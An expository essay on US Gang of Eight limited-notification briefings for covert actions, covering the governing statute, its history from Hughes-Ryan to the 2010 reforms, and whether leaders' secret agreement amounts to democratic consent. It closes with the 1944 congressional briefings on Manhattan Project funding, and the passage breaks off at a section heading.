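# Gang of Eight Briefings as Delegated Democratic Consent

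## What a Gang of Eight briefing is and what the law requires

The Gang of Eight is the informal name for eight leaders of the United States Congress who may hear about a secret operation abroad when other members do not. Four of them are party leaders: the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the Senate's majority and minority leaders. The other four are the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee. Ordinarily a president must report such operations to the full intelligence committees of both chambers. Since 1980 the law has let a president report the most sensitive ones to the eight instead, an exception usually called limited notification.

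The exception matters for democratic government because voters cannot judge a secret operation and Congress cannot debate it openly. A president who has told eight elected leaders about it can still claim that the people's representatives agreed. The strength of that claim depends partly on what one thinks consent requires, and partly on what the eight must legally be told and what they can legally do in response.

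### Covert actions and findings

Gang of Eight briefings concern covert actions approved by the president. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) defines a covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends to hide its own role. The definition excludes intelligence gathering, as well as traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement. It also excludes routine support for other agencies' open work abroad.

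The test for covert action is whether the government intends to hide its role in an activity. The House and Senate negotiators who settled the definition in 1991 explained this in their conference report (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024). If the government acknowledges an activity as its own, officials' lies about its purpose do not make it a covert action. A separate clause forbids any covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or media inside the United States.

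Before a covert action can begin or any agency can spend money on it, the president must determine in a written finding that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, a record made at the time is enough, but a written finding must follow within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and disclose whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help pay for the action or carry it out. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute.

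Normally, the president then reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible and before the action starts.

### How limited notification works

Limited notification changes who gets the report. Under the U.S. Code it runs as follows.

1. The president determines that limiting access to the finding is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States." The statute provides for no outside review of that judgment.
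2. The president reports the finding to the eight, and may add other members of the congressional leadership.
3. The chair of each intelligence committee gets a copy of the finding with the president's signature. The other six leaders have no stated right to a copy.
4. The president supplies a written statement of the reasons for limiting access.
5. The president tells every other member of the two committees that a limited notification has taken place, and gives them a general description of it. The description need only be as full as the reasons for secrecy allow.
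6. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or send the eight a new statement that secrecy is still essential.

The eight must also receive written notice of any significant change to the operation or significant new undertaking under the same finding. When deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider the risk to life, the cost, any expansion of existing authorities, the danger to intelligence sources and the diplomatic damage that disclosure could cause.

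*Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report, treats advance notice as a condition of using the procedure, so a president who wants to tell only eight people has to tell them before the action begins.

Much of this protection is fairly new. Congress added the 180-day rule, the general description and the requirement for written reasons in 2010, after a House attempt to give the committees control over limited notification failed. A 2014 amendment added a duty to plan for leaks. The official text that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026 lists only one later change that looks substantive, from December 2023, and it replaced a single word.

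The 180-day rule is weaker than it sounds because each new statement of reasons starts another 180-day period, and the statute doesn't limit how many times a president may renew. Under the statute, the renewed statement goes only to the Gang of Eight. The 2013 report describes it as going to all committee members, which would at least let them argue with it.

*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the Congressional Research Service's most recent treatment, has a bigger discrepancy with the statute. It says that a president who gives a limited notification must also "fully inform" both committees in a "timely fashion," which would make limited notification a short delay. Under section 3093, that duty arises only when the president has reported a finding to neither the committees nor the eight. Once the eight know, a president who keeps renewing the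 reasons for limiting notification can give the other committee members only a general description for as long as the operation lasts.

### Where the eight came from

For most of the CIA's early history, no statute required anyone to tell Congress about covert operations. CIA directors informally confided in the leaders of a few subcommittees and left few written records. In *The Agency and the Hill*, a CIA history of the agency's dealings with Congress, L. Britt Snider reports finding no documentary evidence that the subcommittees heard about the 1953 coup in Iran or the 1954 coup in Guatemala, before or after, though he thinks their leaders probably learned of both later. A Senate investigation counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975.

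Congress first took control of covert operations by statute in 1974, with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia and other intelligence activities prompted the law. It barred spending on a CIA covert operation unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees of Congress. Six committees qualified at first, and the number rose to eight when the House and Senate each set up an intelligence committee in the mid-1970s.

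Notification under Hughes-Ryan was mostly narrow in practice. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that the briefings were oral, often cursory, and given to the chair, the senior minority member and one or two aides, who could tell no one else. "We were 'established eunuchs,'" the staff director said in a recollection that the CIA history reprints. The CIA disliked the law for its own reasons. Its deputy director, Frank Carlucci, told the House committee that Hughes-Ryan had left the agency's covert action capability "moribund."

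On November 4, 1979, Iranian students overran the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages. Six Americans escaped and hid with Canadian diplomats, and in January 1980 a CIA team posing as a film crew got them out. In April the military tried to rescue the hostages still in the embassy. Three helicopters developed mechanical trouble, the force turned back, and one helicopter struck a refueling aircraft on the ground, killing several Americans. President Jimmy Carter's administration did not tell any congressional committee about either operation until it was over.

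Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood Carter's decision not to tell them. One senior Republican went further: "I say: 'To hell with the Congress.'" Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. "It would have been so easy to tell us," he said, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. He took this as a sign that Carter did not trust the committee, and proposed that next time the administration tell a special group of five or seven, so "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

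Within weeks, Senator Daniel Inouye proposed adding the clause on eight leaders to a bill, and the Senate Intelligence Committee adopted it on May 6, 1980, as its members recorded in *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980). The act also cut the number of committees entitled to reports from eight to two.

Bayh's complaint that Congress had heard nothing helps explain the purpose of these briefings, since telling eight members is much better than telling none. For an operation that will be over in days, telling eight leaders now and the committees next week is a sensible compromise. But the statute lets the eight stand in for the committees in any "extraordinary circumstances," including operations that last for years.

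The 1991 negotiators tried to narrow the use of Gang of Eight briefings. Their report reserves the procedure for a covert action "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They also expected the president to limit knowledge of it just as tightly within the executive branch. That expectation is a useful test of whether a president's claim of sensitivity is sincere, because if hundreds of officials know about a program, it is hard to see why a few dozen committee members cannot. But neither standard made it into the statute, so a president can ignore both without breaking the law.

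### When nobody hears in advance

The president can also tell no one beforehand, not even the eight. In that case the president must "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why they had no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a president who skips the eight at the start cannot limit the later notice to them, but must inform the full committees.

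The word "timely" can be read to allow long delays. In December 1986, during the Iran-Contra affair, Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper advised that the president could lawfully withhold notice of secret arms shipments to Iran from Congress for months. The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) argues that the Constitution gives the president the leading role in foreign affairs, especially in secret diplomacy and intelligence, and that any reporting duty Congress imposes must leave room for that role. Cooper concluded that the president may wait at least until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success, and that he has "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify.

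On Cooper's reading, notice could be "timely" even years later, when nobody in Congress could do anything about the operation, because disclosure might threaten a long-running operation for as long as it runs. Cooper conceded in a footnote to the opinion that some dispute was possible, and that "urgent time pressures" had kept him from analyzing the arguments on both sides.

Both intelligence committees rejected the opinion. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill that would have set a 48-hour limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), but it never reached the House floor. By October 1989 the White House and leading senators had reportedly agreed to a looser standard. The Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy* quoted an unnamed source as saying that in most cases lawmakers would get prior notice or hear "in a few days."

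President George H. W. Bush then made much the same promise in letters to the two committees. He expected to give prior notice in almost all instances and, in the rare exceptions, to give notice "within a few days." If he withheld notice for longer, he would rely on "authorities granted this office by the Constitution."

Congress rewrote the whole scheme in 1991, on its second attempt. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the second bill, Bush had refused to sign the first mainly because of a sentence in the definition of covert action. The new act repealed Hughes-Ryan but kept the phrase "in a timely fashion." The negotiators wrote that keeping the phrase implied no agreement with Cooper, and that in their view it meant a few days. Congress has never accepted the claim that the Constitution lets a president wait longer, but the negotiators admitted that if it does,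 no statute can take that power away, and that only the courts could settle the question.

### No veto, and a weak hold on the money

The president can go ahead with an operation that all eight leaders think is a terrible idea, even when the system works as designed and they hear about it in good time.

Under section 3091 of the U.S. Code, the intelligence committees' approval is explicitly not "a condition precedent" to starting an intelligence activity. The language goes back to Senator Howard Baker, who asked for a similar proviso in 1976, when the Senate was setting up its intelligence committee. He wanted to make clear that the Senate was asking for "prior consultation" and not "prior consent or approval." Four years later, the Senate Intelligence Committee applied the same distinction to the Gang of Eight, writing that notifying them "calls only for prior consultation, and in no way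 suggests prior approval."

Notice means being told of a decision, consultation means being asked for a view on it, and consent means giving an agreement without which the decision should not go ahead. The statute guarantees the eight notice, with the exception for emergencies and constitutional claims. Its sponsors hoped for consultation, which they thought would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions," but they explicitly disclaimed consent. A leader's agreement might still amount to consent in some moral or political sense, but the authority for that claim would have to come from somewhere other than this law.

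Consultation can still influence covert operations. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, testified in 1980 that the committees' reviews of findings had influenced how the agency carried them out, and that the influence was "absolutely" beneficial. A president who meets firm opposition from leaders of both parties has to think about what happens if the operation goes wrong.

Congress's strongest tool, in principle, is its power over spending. Intelligence agencies may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. But new covert actions do not usually need a new vote, because the CIA can start them with money from the Reserve for Contingencies, a sum Congress provides each year. The director must notify the appropriate committees, under the same reporting rules as for findings, but does not need their approval.

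Congress gets its chance to act later, when the CIA asks it to refill the reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the eight could then urge the intelligence committees not to replenish the money. To do so effectively, they would have to tell the committees what the money was for, which limited notification is meant to avoid. By then the operation may have been running for most of a year.

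The eight are also poorly suited to control funding. They do not vote as a body, and the two Senate leaders, who sit on the Senate's intelligence committee by virtue of their office, have no vote there and do not count toward a quorum under the resolution in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*.

### Who decides when the others hear

The people who wrote the 1980 act seem to have imagined a more active role for the eight. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said the full committees would learn of an operation when the eight leaders decided the time was right. Under the act, the committees were to establish whatever procedures they needed. The Senate Intelligence Committee suggested, for example, that a committee might assign particular members to receive highly sensitive information on behalf of the rest.

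That would have made the eight something like real delegates, chosen for the job by the committees and told when to report back, but it did not happen. When the Congressional Research Service looked at the committees' rules in 2013, it found detailed provisions on how the committees do business but apparently none on Gang of Eight notifications. Members who had taken part said the procedures that did exist had come about at the executive branch's insistence. The 2010 reform moved further from Huddleston's idea, since the president decides every 180 days whether the secret should stay with the eight.

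### What stops a briefed member from talking

The best-known restrictions on the eight come from custom. Restricted briefings take place "without any written record or notetaking," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained in 2006 that members in these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, reportedly said that he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert during George W. Bush's presidency. "We were at a huge disadvantage," Reyes said, because the administration "called the shots."

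Section 3093 contains none of these bans. It calls for considerable documentation, including a signed finding and a record of which members the president told and when.

The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2013 that arguably no statute restricts whether or how the committees' leaders share what they have learned with other members of their committees. Its researchers also found no statutory provision on access for staff with security clearances. There is precedent for sharing. Bayh recalled that Carter had told him of several sensitive matters without telling the committee. Bayh and the senior Republican, Barry Goldwater, kept some to themselves and decided to pass others on.

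A committee leader who feels alone with a secret therefore appears to have a lawful way to share it. Leaders still have reason to hesitate, because an administration that sees its secrets spread may tell them less next time. That "arguably no statute" forbids sharing is also little reassurance to someone who cannot ask a lawyer about it.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives members some protection if they disclose a covert action publicly, because no one may question them "in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put them in the record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* the next year that the clause covered his conduct at the hearing, but not his arrangements for a private publisher to print the papers. A leader who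 described a covert action on the Senate floor should therefore be safe from prosecution for the speech, but would not have that protection for telling a reporter.

The clause does nothing to stop a chamber from punishing its own members, up to expulsion, and both chambers have rules on secrets. House members swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. The Senate's procedure, which the Senate Intelligence Committee reprinted in 1980, lets the committee publish classified information if it follows a set path:

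- Any member of the committee can ask for a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet to hold one within five days.
- If it votes to disclose, the president has five days to object personally and in writing.
- If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the whole Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in the open without revealing what the secret is.

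The House has a similar process. In 1975, before the Senate's rule existed, a Senate committee published a report on CIA assassination plots over President Gerald Ford's objections, after a secret session of the full Senate in which nobody disapproved.

But that process begins with a committee vote. After a limited notification, most of the committee has only a general description, so a leader who wanted to use the process would first have to tell the committee more. The chairs and senior minority members can at least vote on disclosure. The four party leaders are nonvoting members of their chamber's intelligence committee by virtue of their office, so they would have to leave the decision to the voting members or speak out alone.

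### The Gang of Four

A smaller group, the Gang of Four, receives briefings that have even less basis in law. It consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, without the party leaders. Since 1980 it has mostly been briefed on sensitive activities other than covert action, chiefly intelligence collection programs. The practice is older than the intelligence committees, and according to the Congressional Research Service it is not based on any statute or committee rule. Committee leaders have generally accepted the practice.

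Officials who defend the practice point to a qualification in the law, which requires agencies to keep the committees informed of their activities "to the extent consistent with due regard for" protecting sensitive sources and methods. James Clapper, at his confirmation as director of national intelligence, read this as giving him some latitude to decide how to inform the committee, but not whether to do so. Some critics reply that the practice is unlawful because Congress wrote an exception only for covert action.

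The duty to give written reasons, the 180-day review and the general description for other committee members apply to covert action findings, not to Gang of Four briefings. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that administrations also brief all eight leaders on especially sensitive activities that are not covert actions, a practice the statute does not address. Those briefings go to the group Congress chose in 1980, but without the statutory safeguards for covert action.

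## When a leader's agreement could count as democratic consent

A president who tells eight congressional leaders about a covert action has obeyed the statute, which doesn't require anyone in Congress to approve. Saying that Congress agreed to the action is therefore a much bigger claim. It could still be true in a moral sense, depending on what consent requires and whether eight people can consent for everyone else.

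Consent gives someone a right to act, which notice and consultation do not. A surgeon can tell a patient about an operation and ask what he thinks of it, but she gains the right to operate only when he signs the consent form.

*Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979) defines consent in much this way. To consent is to knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily give someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting may act, and to take on an obligation not to interfere. A leader who consented to a covert action therefore goes back on an undertaking if she denounces it after the newspapers find out, while a leader who was only told about it is free to oppose it at any time.

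The definition also leaves unclear what the eight could give the president by agreeing. He can start a covert action without their agreement, so it gives him no new right. He does need things from Congress, chiefly money and changes to the law, but only Congress as a whole can provide them. If the eight consent to anything, they must be doing so on behalf of Congress, which in turn acts for the voters.

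### The case for a chain of authority

Voters elect Congress, and Congress passes a law naming eight of its leaders to hear about the most sensitive operations. If the eight hear a plan and let it go ahead, the president supposedly has the people's agreement, given indirectly through Congress and then through those leaders.

There is a reasonable case for treating a leader's agreement as democratic consent. Congress created the Gang of Eight arrangement in 1980 and has revised it since, so presidents did not simply force it on the legislature. Large bodies routinely delegate work to small groups, and information shared with all 535 members of Congress would be unlikely to stay secret.

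The eight always include four members of each party, so at least four have no partisan reason to protect the president. An opposition leader who keeps quiet about a foolish operation may be giving up a political advantage, which makes the silence slightly stronger evidence of agreement.

The eight also get their jobs through other members of Congress. The whole House elects the Speaker, the parties in each chamber choose their other leaders, and those leaders largely decide who leads the intelligence committees. A voter in Ohio may never have voted for any of the eight, but her representative had some say in choosing them.

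The most ambitious argument is that representatives need not do what voters want. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that, once elected, their representative was a member of Parliament, not of Bristol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* uses the speech to illustrate a trustee, a representative who follows his own judgment about what is best. A delegate instead follows constituents' expressed preferences.

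If leaders are trustees, secrecy is less of a problem, because they don't need to know what the public thinks of an operation before agreeing to it. Burke even believed that a city could be represented without electing anyone. Birmingham sent no members to Parliament, but he thought Bristol's members could speak for it because both cities had an interest in trade. By the same reasoning, a senator from one state could speak for the whole country's interest in security.

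But this argument requires accepting Burke's assumptions, which Pitkin (1967) sets out in *The Concept of Representation*. Burke thought that interests were objective and few, and that an elite could discover them on behalf of a public unable to govern itself. People who disagree about a covert action often disagree about what the national interest is, so eight well-informed people cannot settle whether the United States should help overthrow a foreign government just by studying the facts more closely.

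Burke's argument also fits the full committees better than the eight. He called Parliament "a deliberative assembly of one nation," and in his account trustees earned their independence by debating with one another before they decided. Leaders who each hear a briefing and then keep it to themselves do not have that debate.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers a version of trusteeship without Burke's elitism. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes her "selection model," in which voters focus on choosing representatives who already share their aims, then put less effort into monitoring and punishing them. Many people choose politicians this way, and it seems reasonable to trust such a politician with a secret. But Mansbridge still expects representatives to explain what they did and why, and she thinks the model works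 only when voters and representatives share the same aims. Voters who never hear about a decision cannot use it to check whether their representative still shares their aims.

### Where the chain may break

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because it is "but a delegated Power from the People" and those who hold it "cannot pass it over to others." He reasoned that the people had agreed to live under laws made by the representatives they had chosen, so nobody else could make laws for them.

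This argument, from section 141, gives critics of the briefings only limited support. Locke was writing about making laws, and a leader who approves a covert action isn't making one. Locke also accepted consent through representatives. He wrote that taxes require the consent of the majority, given "either by themselves, or their Representatives chosen by them." He treated foreign affairs as a separate power that laws fixed in advance could guide only loosely.

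A different part of section 141 raises a stronger objection to counting the eight leaders' agreement as democratic consent. Locke reasoned that because the legislature's power comes from a grant, it can be "no other, than what that positive Grant conveyed." The same rule applies when Congress delegates to its own members. Congress gave the eight a right to hear about covert actions but not to approve them on its behalf, and the sponsors of the 1980 act disclaimed any such idea. The objection doesn't depend on the rest of Locke's theory, because anyone who acts for others has only the authority they were given.

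Locke also insisted that governments rule by "promulgated standing Laws," so that people would know their duties and rulers would stay within bounds. This objection has little force against most covert actions, because an operation abroad usually imposes no duties on Americans. It has much more force against a secret program that affects people at home, especially if the government's interpretation of the law is also secret.

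American constitutional law also limits what a few members of Congress can do. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration statute that let the Attorney General suspend a person's deportation and let either chamber of Congress overrule that decision. The House had voted to overrule the suspension of Chadha's deportation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this vote was lawmaking because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Congress could do that only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto.

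Between 1932 and 1975 Congress wrote 295 veto-type procedures into 196 statutes. The majority accepted that the one-chamber veto might be useful but struck it down. It found only four provisions in the Constitution that let one chamber act alone with the force of law on people outside Congress: the House may impeach officials, and the Senate may try them, approve appointments and ratify treaties. None of these provisions mentions a group of leaders.

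The briefings are consistent with *Chadha*, which lists "formal reporting requirements" among the tools Congress may use to oversee the executive. But under *Chadha*, the eight cannot change the law by agreeing to something, so a program that a statute forbids is still illegal even if all eight approve it.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that when neither chamber vetoed the Attorney General's decision, their silence amounted to approval. The majority replied that Congress could not "in effect enact Executive proposals into law by mere silence." On that reasoning, eight members cannot make law by staying silent, because even all 535 cannot.

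*Chadha* also limits reform. Congress probably could not pass a law giving the eight a binding veto over covert actions, because that looks like the legislative veto the Court struck down, exercised by fewer members. A president could still promise to drop any operation the eight opposed, which would give them a real power to refuse, but only for as long as the president kept the promise.

Leaders might still be able to give consent that matters morally but has no legal force. The main difficulty is holding them to account afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin wanted representatives to keep their independence, as trustees do, but to act in ways that protect people's ability to authorize them and hold them to account. She would judge representatives who go against their constituents' wishes by the reasons they give.

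Secret approval meets half of this standard. Voters and colleagues put the eight in office but cannot hold them to account for a decision kept secret from them. A leader could approve something most of the country would strongly oppose and still easily win reelection. Opening the files decades later helps historians more than voters, because most of the leaders have retired or died by then.

### What lawyers mean by acquiescence

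Even if the eight have no special authority, government lawyers have another way to argue that Congress has accepted something. When the branches dispute who holds a power, lawyers look at what presidents have done over the years and whether Congress objected. *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (Bradley and Morrison, 2012) gives the example of Libya in 2011. Justice Department lawyers concluded that President Barack Obama could conduct military operations there without a vote in Congress, relying on past presidential uses of force in which they said Congress had acquiesced.

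Such arguments have had real effects. In *History and the Separation of Powers*, Chachko (2025) credits Curtis Bradley's later book on practice in foreign affairs with showing that sustained practice has redefined the powers of both branches.

The legal scholar Michael Glennon, whom Bradley and Morrison quote, has a test for when a custom should count. One branch must have acted, not merely claimed the authority to act, and the other must have been "on notice" of the act and acquiesced. The notice requirement is hard to apply to covert action when only eight of the 535 members of Congress know about it, because whether their knowledge counts as the knowledge of Congress is the question in dispute.

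Lawyers also disagree about what acquiescence proves. Some treat it as a sign that both branches think a practice is lawful, or at least workable. Others treat it as a waiver, which Bradley and Morrison compare to adverse possession, the rule that lets someone who has occupied land for long enough become its owner. The previous owner never agrees to this but loses the land by waiting too long to object. Adverse possession also requires the occupier to use the land openly, whereas covert action is secret.

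Bradley and Morrison are wary of inferring much from congressional silence, even when the practice is public. To stop a president by statute, Congress has to get a bill through both chambers and past a likely veto. Individual members gain little from defending Congress's institutional power, and most are more loyal to their party than to their branch. Bradley and Morrison therefore want a high standard for finding congressional acquiescence, with a strong preference for affirmative evidence. They would also count hearings, nonbinding resolutions and other informal objections as evidence against acquiescence.

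In public disputes, it seems right that isolated objections from a few members should not defeat decades of settled practice. That rule works badly for secret disputes, because an objection in a closed briefing leads to no hearing or resolution that anyone could count, and only a few members were in a position to object in the first place.

Even good evidence of acquiescence would fall short of consent. Acquiescence builds up over many years and concerns which branch holds a type of power, while consent is a person's agreement to a particular thing they know about. Congress can acquiesce because its members are distracted or loyal to the president's party, but distraction can't produce consent. Bradley and Morrison also doubt that the branches should have unlimited freedom to trade powers where individual liberty is at stake. A court might reasonably take forty years of Gang of Eight briefings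 as evidence that limited notification is lawful, but they would be a poor reason to conclude that citizens had agreed to what the eight leaders heard.

### Saying nothing in a secret briefing

Silence is sometimes consent. Simmons imagines a board meeting at which the chairman proposes moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have consented to the change as surely as if they had voted for it, and they ought to turn up on Tuesday.

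Simmons thinks silence can work this way when five conditions hold:

1. The situation plainly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The last two conditions are not met if a chairman will hear objections only from members willing to cut off an arm. The full set of conditions also rules out much of what Locke called tacit consent. He thought people consented to a government merely by traveling on its highways. Simmons replied that travelers may not intend to consent, and that nobody can consent without meaning to.

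Suppose a Senate minority leader goes to a secure room for half an hour. Two officials describe a plan to pay and arm a faction in another country. She cannot take notes or bring an aide. She asks a couple of questions, says nothing for or against the plan, thanks the officials and leaves.

A leader at a Gang of Eight briefing probably does not know that anyone wants her consent. The officials came to inform her, so she could reasonably treat the meeting as notice, and her silence would then be little evidence that she agrees. The officials could fix this by telling her that the president will take silence as agreement, though she would then probably say something.

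The deadline for objecting is also unclear. A leader could object in the room, after thirty minutes with material she has never seen, or write to the White House later, as Senator Jay Rockefeller did in 2003 after a briefing on surveillance. But nobody has told her how long she has, and the operation may start the next morning. If it runs for years, it is hard to say when her silence counted as final consent.

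The remaining conditions favor the president. It is not difficult to tell two officials that their plan is a mistake. Simmons says that a board member's silence would still count as consent if he were merely nervous about talking to the chairman or afraid of being refused a lift to the station. A leader who keeps quiet in the briefing because she doesn't want to look weak, or because the White House might tell her less next time, is in much the same position and has a poor excuse. She has a decent excuse for not telling the voters, since her own chamber could punish or even expel her for going public.

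Even if all five conditions held, the leader could agree only to what she knew about. If the officials didn't tell her that the faction planned to murder its rivals, she has not consented to helping with the murders. Simmons allows people to confirm afterwards that they meant their silence as agreement, so a leader who later tells colleagues she supported the plan removes some of the doubt about whether her silence was agreement.

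Other philosophers are more accepting of tacit consent. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. Applied to a briefing, this would put the burden on the leader to show that she disagreed. A leader with no notes has little evidence that she did, and voters do not know there is anything to rebut.

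*Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition might well cover a leader who could have objected to a program and did not. It does not help establish the consent of everyone else, because when people have never heard of a program, their lack of dissent shows only that it has stayed secret.

### Six conditions for delegated consent

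Eight leaders could give delegated consent, meaning agreement on behalf of a larger body that has authorized them, if they met the following conditions.

1. They have authority to act for others. Congress or the voters have given them the power to agree, as well as the right to listen.
2. They know the material facts. These include anything likely to change a reasonable person's answer, such as the legal basis for the program, its main risks and serious doubts within the government.
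3. They have the means to judge those facts, which usually means time, documents and advice from people who do not work for the president.
4. They have a real power to refuse. If they say no, the program does not go ahead, whether because of a law or because the president has committed to respect their answer.
5. They perform a recorded act of agreement. Someone writes down at the time who agreed and to what, and there is a rule for what happens if the eight disagree among themselves.
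6. They are later answerable to those they represent. Colleagues, and eventually voters, learn enough to judge the decision while they can still do something about it.

Most of these conditions come in degrees. A leader with a lawyer and a week to think is better able to consent than one with half an hour and no lawyer. Without the power to refuse, however, even the most careful and well-informed discussion is only consultation. A program could also meet all six conditions and still be illegal or a very bad idea.

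A defender of trusteeship would relax the requirements of authority and answerability. On this view, leaders do not need specific permission to approve secret programs, because their offices already carry a general trust to act for the country. Voters also do not need to learn about each decision in time to punish the leader for it. It may be enough that they can judge a leader's character and general record at elections, and that the leader explains her decisions once secrecy is no longer necessary.

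Some trustees might also accept a spoken yes instead of a written one, though a leader who has to explain her decision ten years later will want a record of it. Defenders of trusteeship should care about the other conditions more than anyone else does. Trustees are given so much freedom because they are expected to use their judgment, and they cannot do that if officials hide the facts from them or ignore their answer.

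## Congressional leaders and the atomic bomb budget, 1943–1945

In 1944, decades before Congress wrote the Gang of Eight into law, seven congressional leaders agreed to find money for the atomic bomb, which most of their colleagues had never heard of. A president can start a covert action without anyone in Congress agreeing to it, but the bomb cost far too much to fund from existing budgets for long. The War Department needed the leaders' help, so they could have refused. This makes the bomb a better candidate for delegated consent than most secret programs.

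The army took over atomic bomb research in 1942 and expanded it into the Manhattan Project. Fear of a German bomb drove the work. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Energy Department history, that fear lasted until 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos investigated German research.

### Keeping the committees out

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, did not want to explain the atomic bomb project to Congress. In a December 1942 report to President Franklin Roosevelt, published by the National Security Archive, he warned that defending a funding request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. He wanted $315 million that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Another document in the archive's collection recommends letting the army's engineers sign contracts for more money than they had and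 cover the difference once Congress provided the funds, so Congress would have been paying for commitments it did not know about.

Roosevelt approved the full-scale program on December 28, 1942. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bush's report itemized about $500 million, roughly a quarter of what the bomb eventually cost. At first the money came from funds Congress had already given the army's engineers, so nobody had to ask Congress for more. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shared information only with people who needed it for their work, a rule he also applied to members of Congress.

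The first serious challenge came from Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated the war effort for waste and took an interest in a huge plant near Pasco, Washington. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) recalled the dispute in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, addressed to Henry Stimson. The committee had decided to visit the plant, the War Department refused to allow it, and Stimson wrote to the committee about the matter.

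Patterson gave no date for the refusal, but newspaper reports place the committee's interest in 1943. Late that year, a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington state. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, wire services picked up the story before wartime censors had it withdrawn.

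Pry's 2010 study for the Defense Department, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, credits Stimson with persuading Truman to drop his inquiry until after the war. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* gives the same account. Truman's committee was responsible for checking on expensive war projects, but he accepted a cabinet secretary's word. The committee may not have dropped the matter entirely, since a Truman Library index has an entry for one of its investigators, Fred Canfil, looking into the plant. Truman himself did not learn what the plant was for until he became president in April 1945.

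### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project had outgrown the engineers' budget. Its leaders thought they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, so they had to ask Congress for new money. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, to brief the leaders of both parties.

On February 18, Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to the office of House Speaker Sam Rayburn, where Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin joined them. Stimson described the project's history, its construction program and rough schedule, what it had cost so far and what it would cost to finish. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall explained how it fitted into the strategy for winning the war.

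Neither the National Counterintelligence Center's account nor Groves's recollection of the meeting, which Pry reprints, mentions Germany. Still, it would be odd if the subject never came up, since officials could hardly have explained the hurry without it, and Allied intelligence at the time suggested that the Germans might be well advanced.

The House leaders agreed without reservation. They said the expense was justified and promised to find a way to handle the money in committee without revealing its purpose. According to Groves, they also said the department would not have to explain anything further to the Appropriations Committee. Bush came away thinking the three were "exceedingly anxious to be of aid."

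The Senate's leaders did not get the same briefing until June, when Stimson and Bush gave it to Alben Barkley, the majority leader, and Wallace White, the minority leader. The War Department's budget officer stood in for Marshall. Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the chair and senior minority member of the subcommittee that handled military appropriations, also attended. Stimson recalled that all four were very impressed and promised to help, to "keep absolute silence" and to prevent public discussion. The new fiscal year was at most a few weeks away, so a skeptical senator would have had little time to investigate.

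Officials told these seven leaders, four Democrats and three Republicans, what the weapon was, what it might do and what it would cost. But everything the leaders heard came from people who wanted the money, and neither account describes anyone bringing in an independent expert. The leaders could still have refused, but the army was already building its plants, so refusing would have meant abandoning the project in the middle of a war.

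### How the money got through

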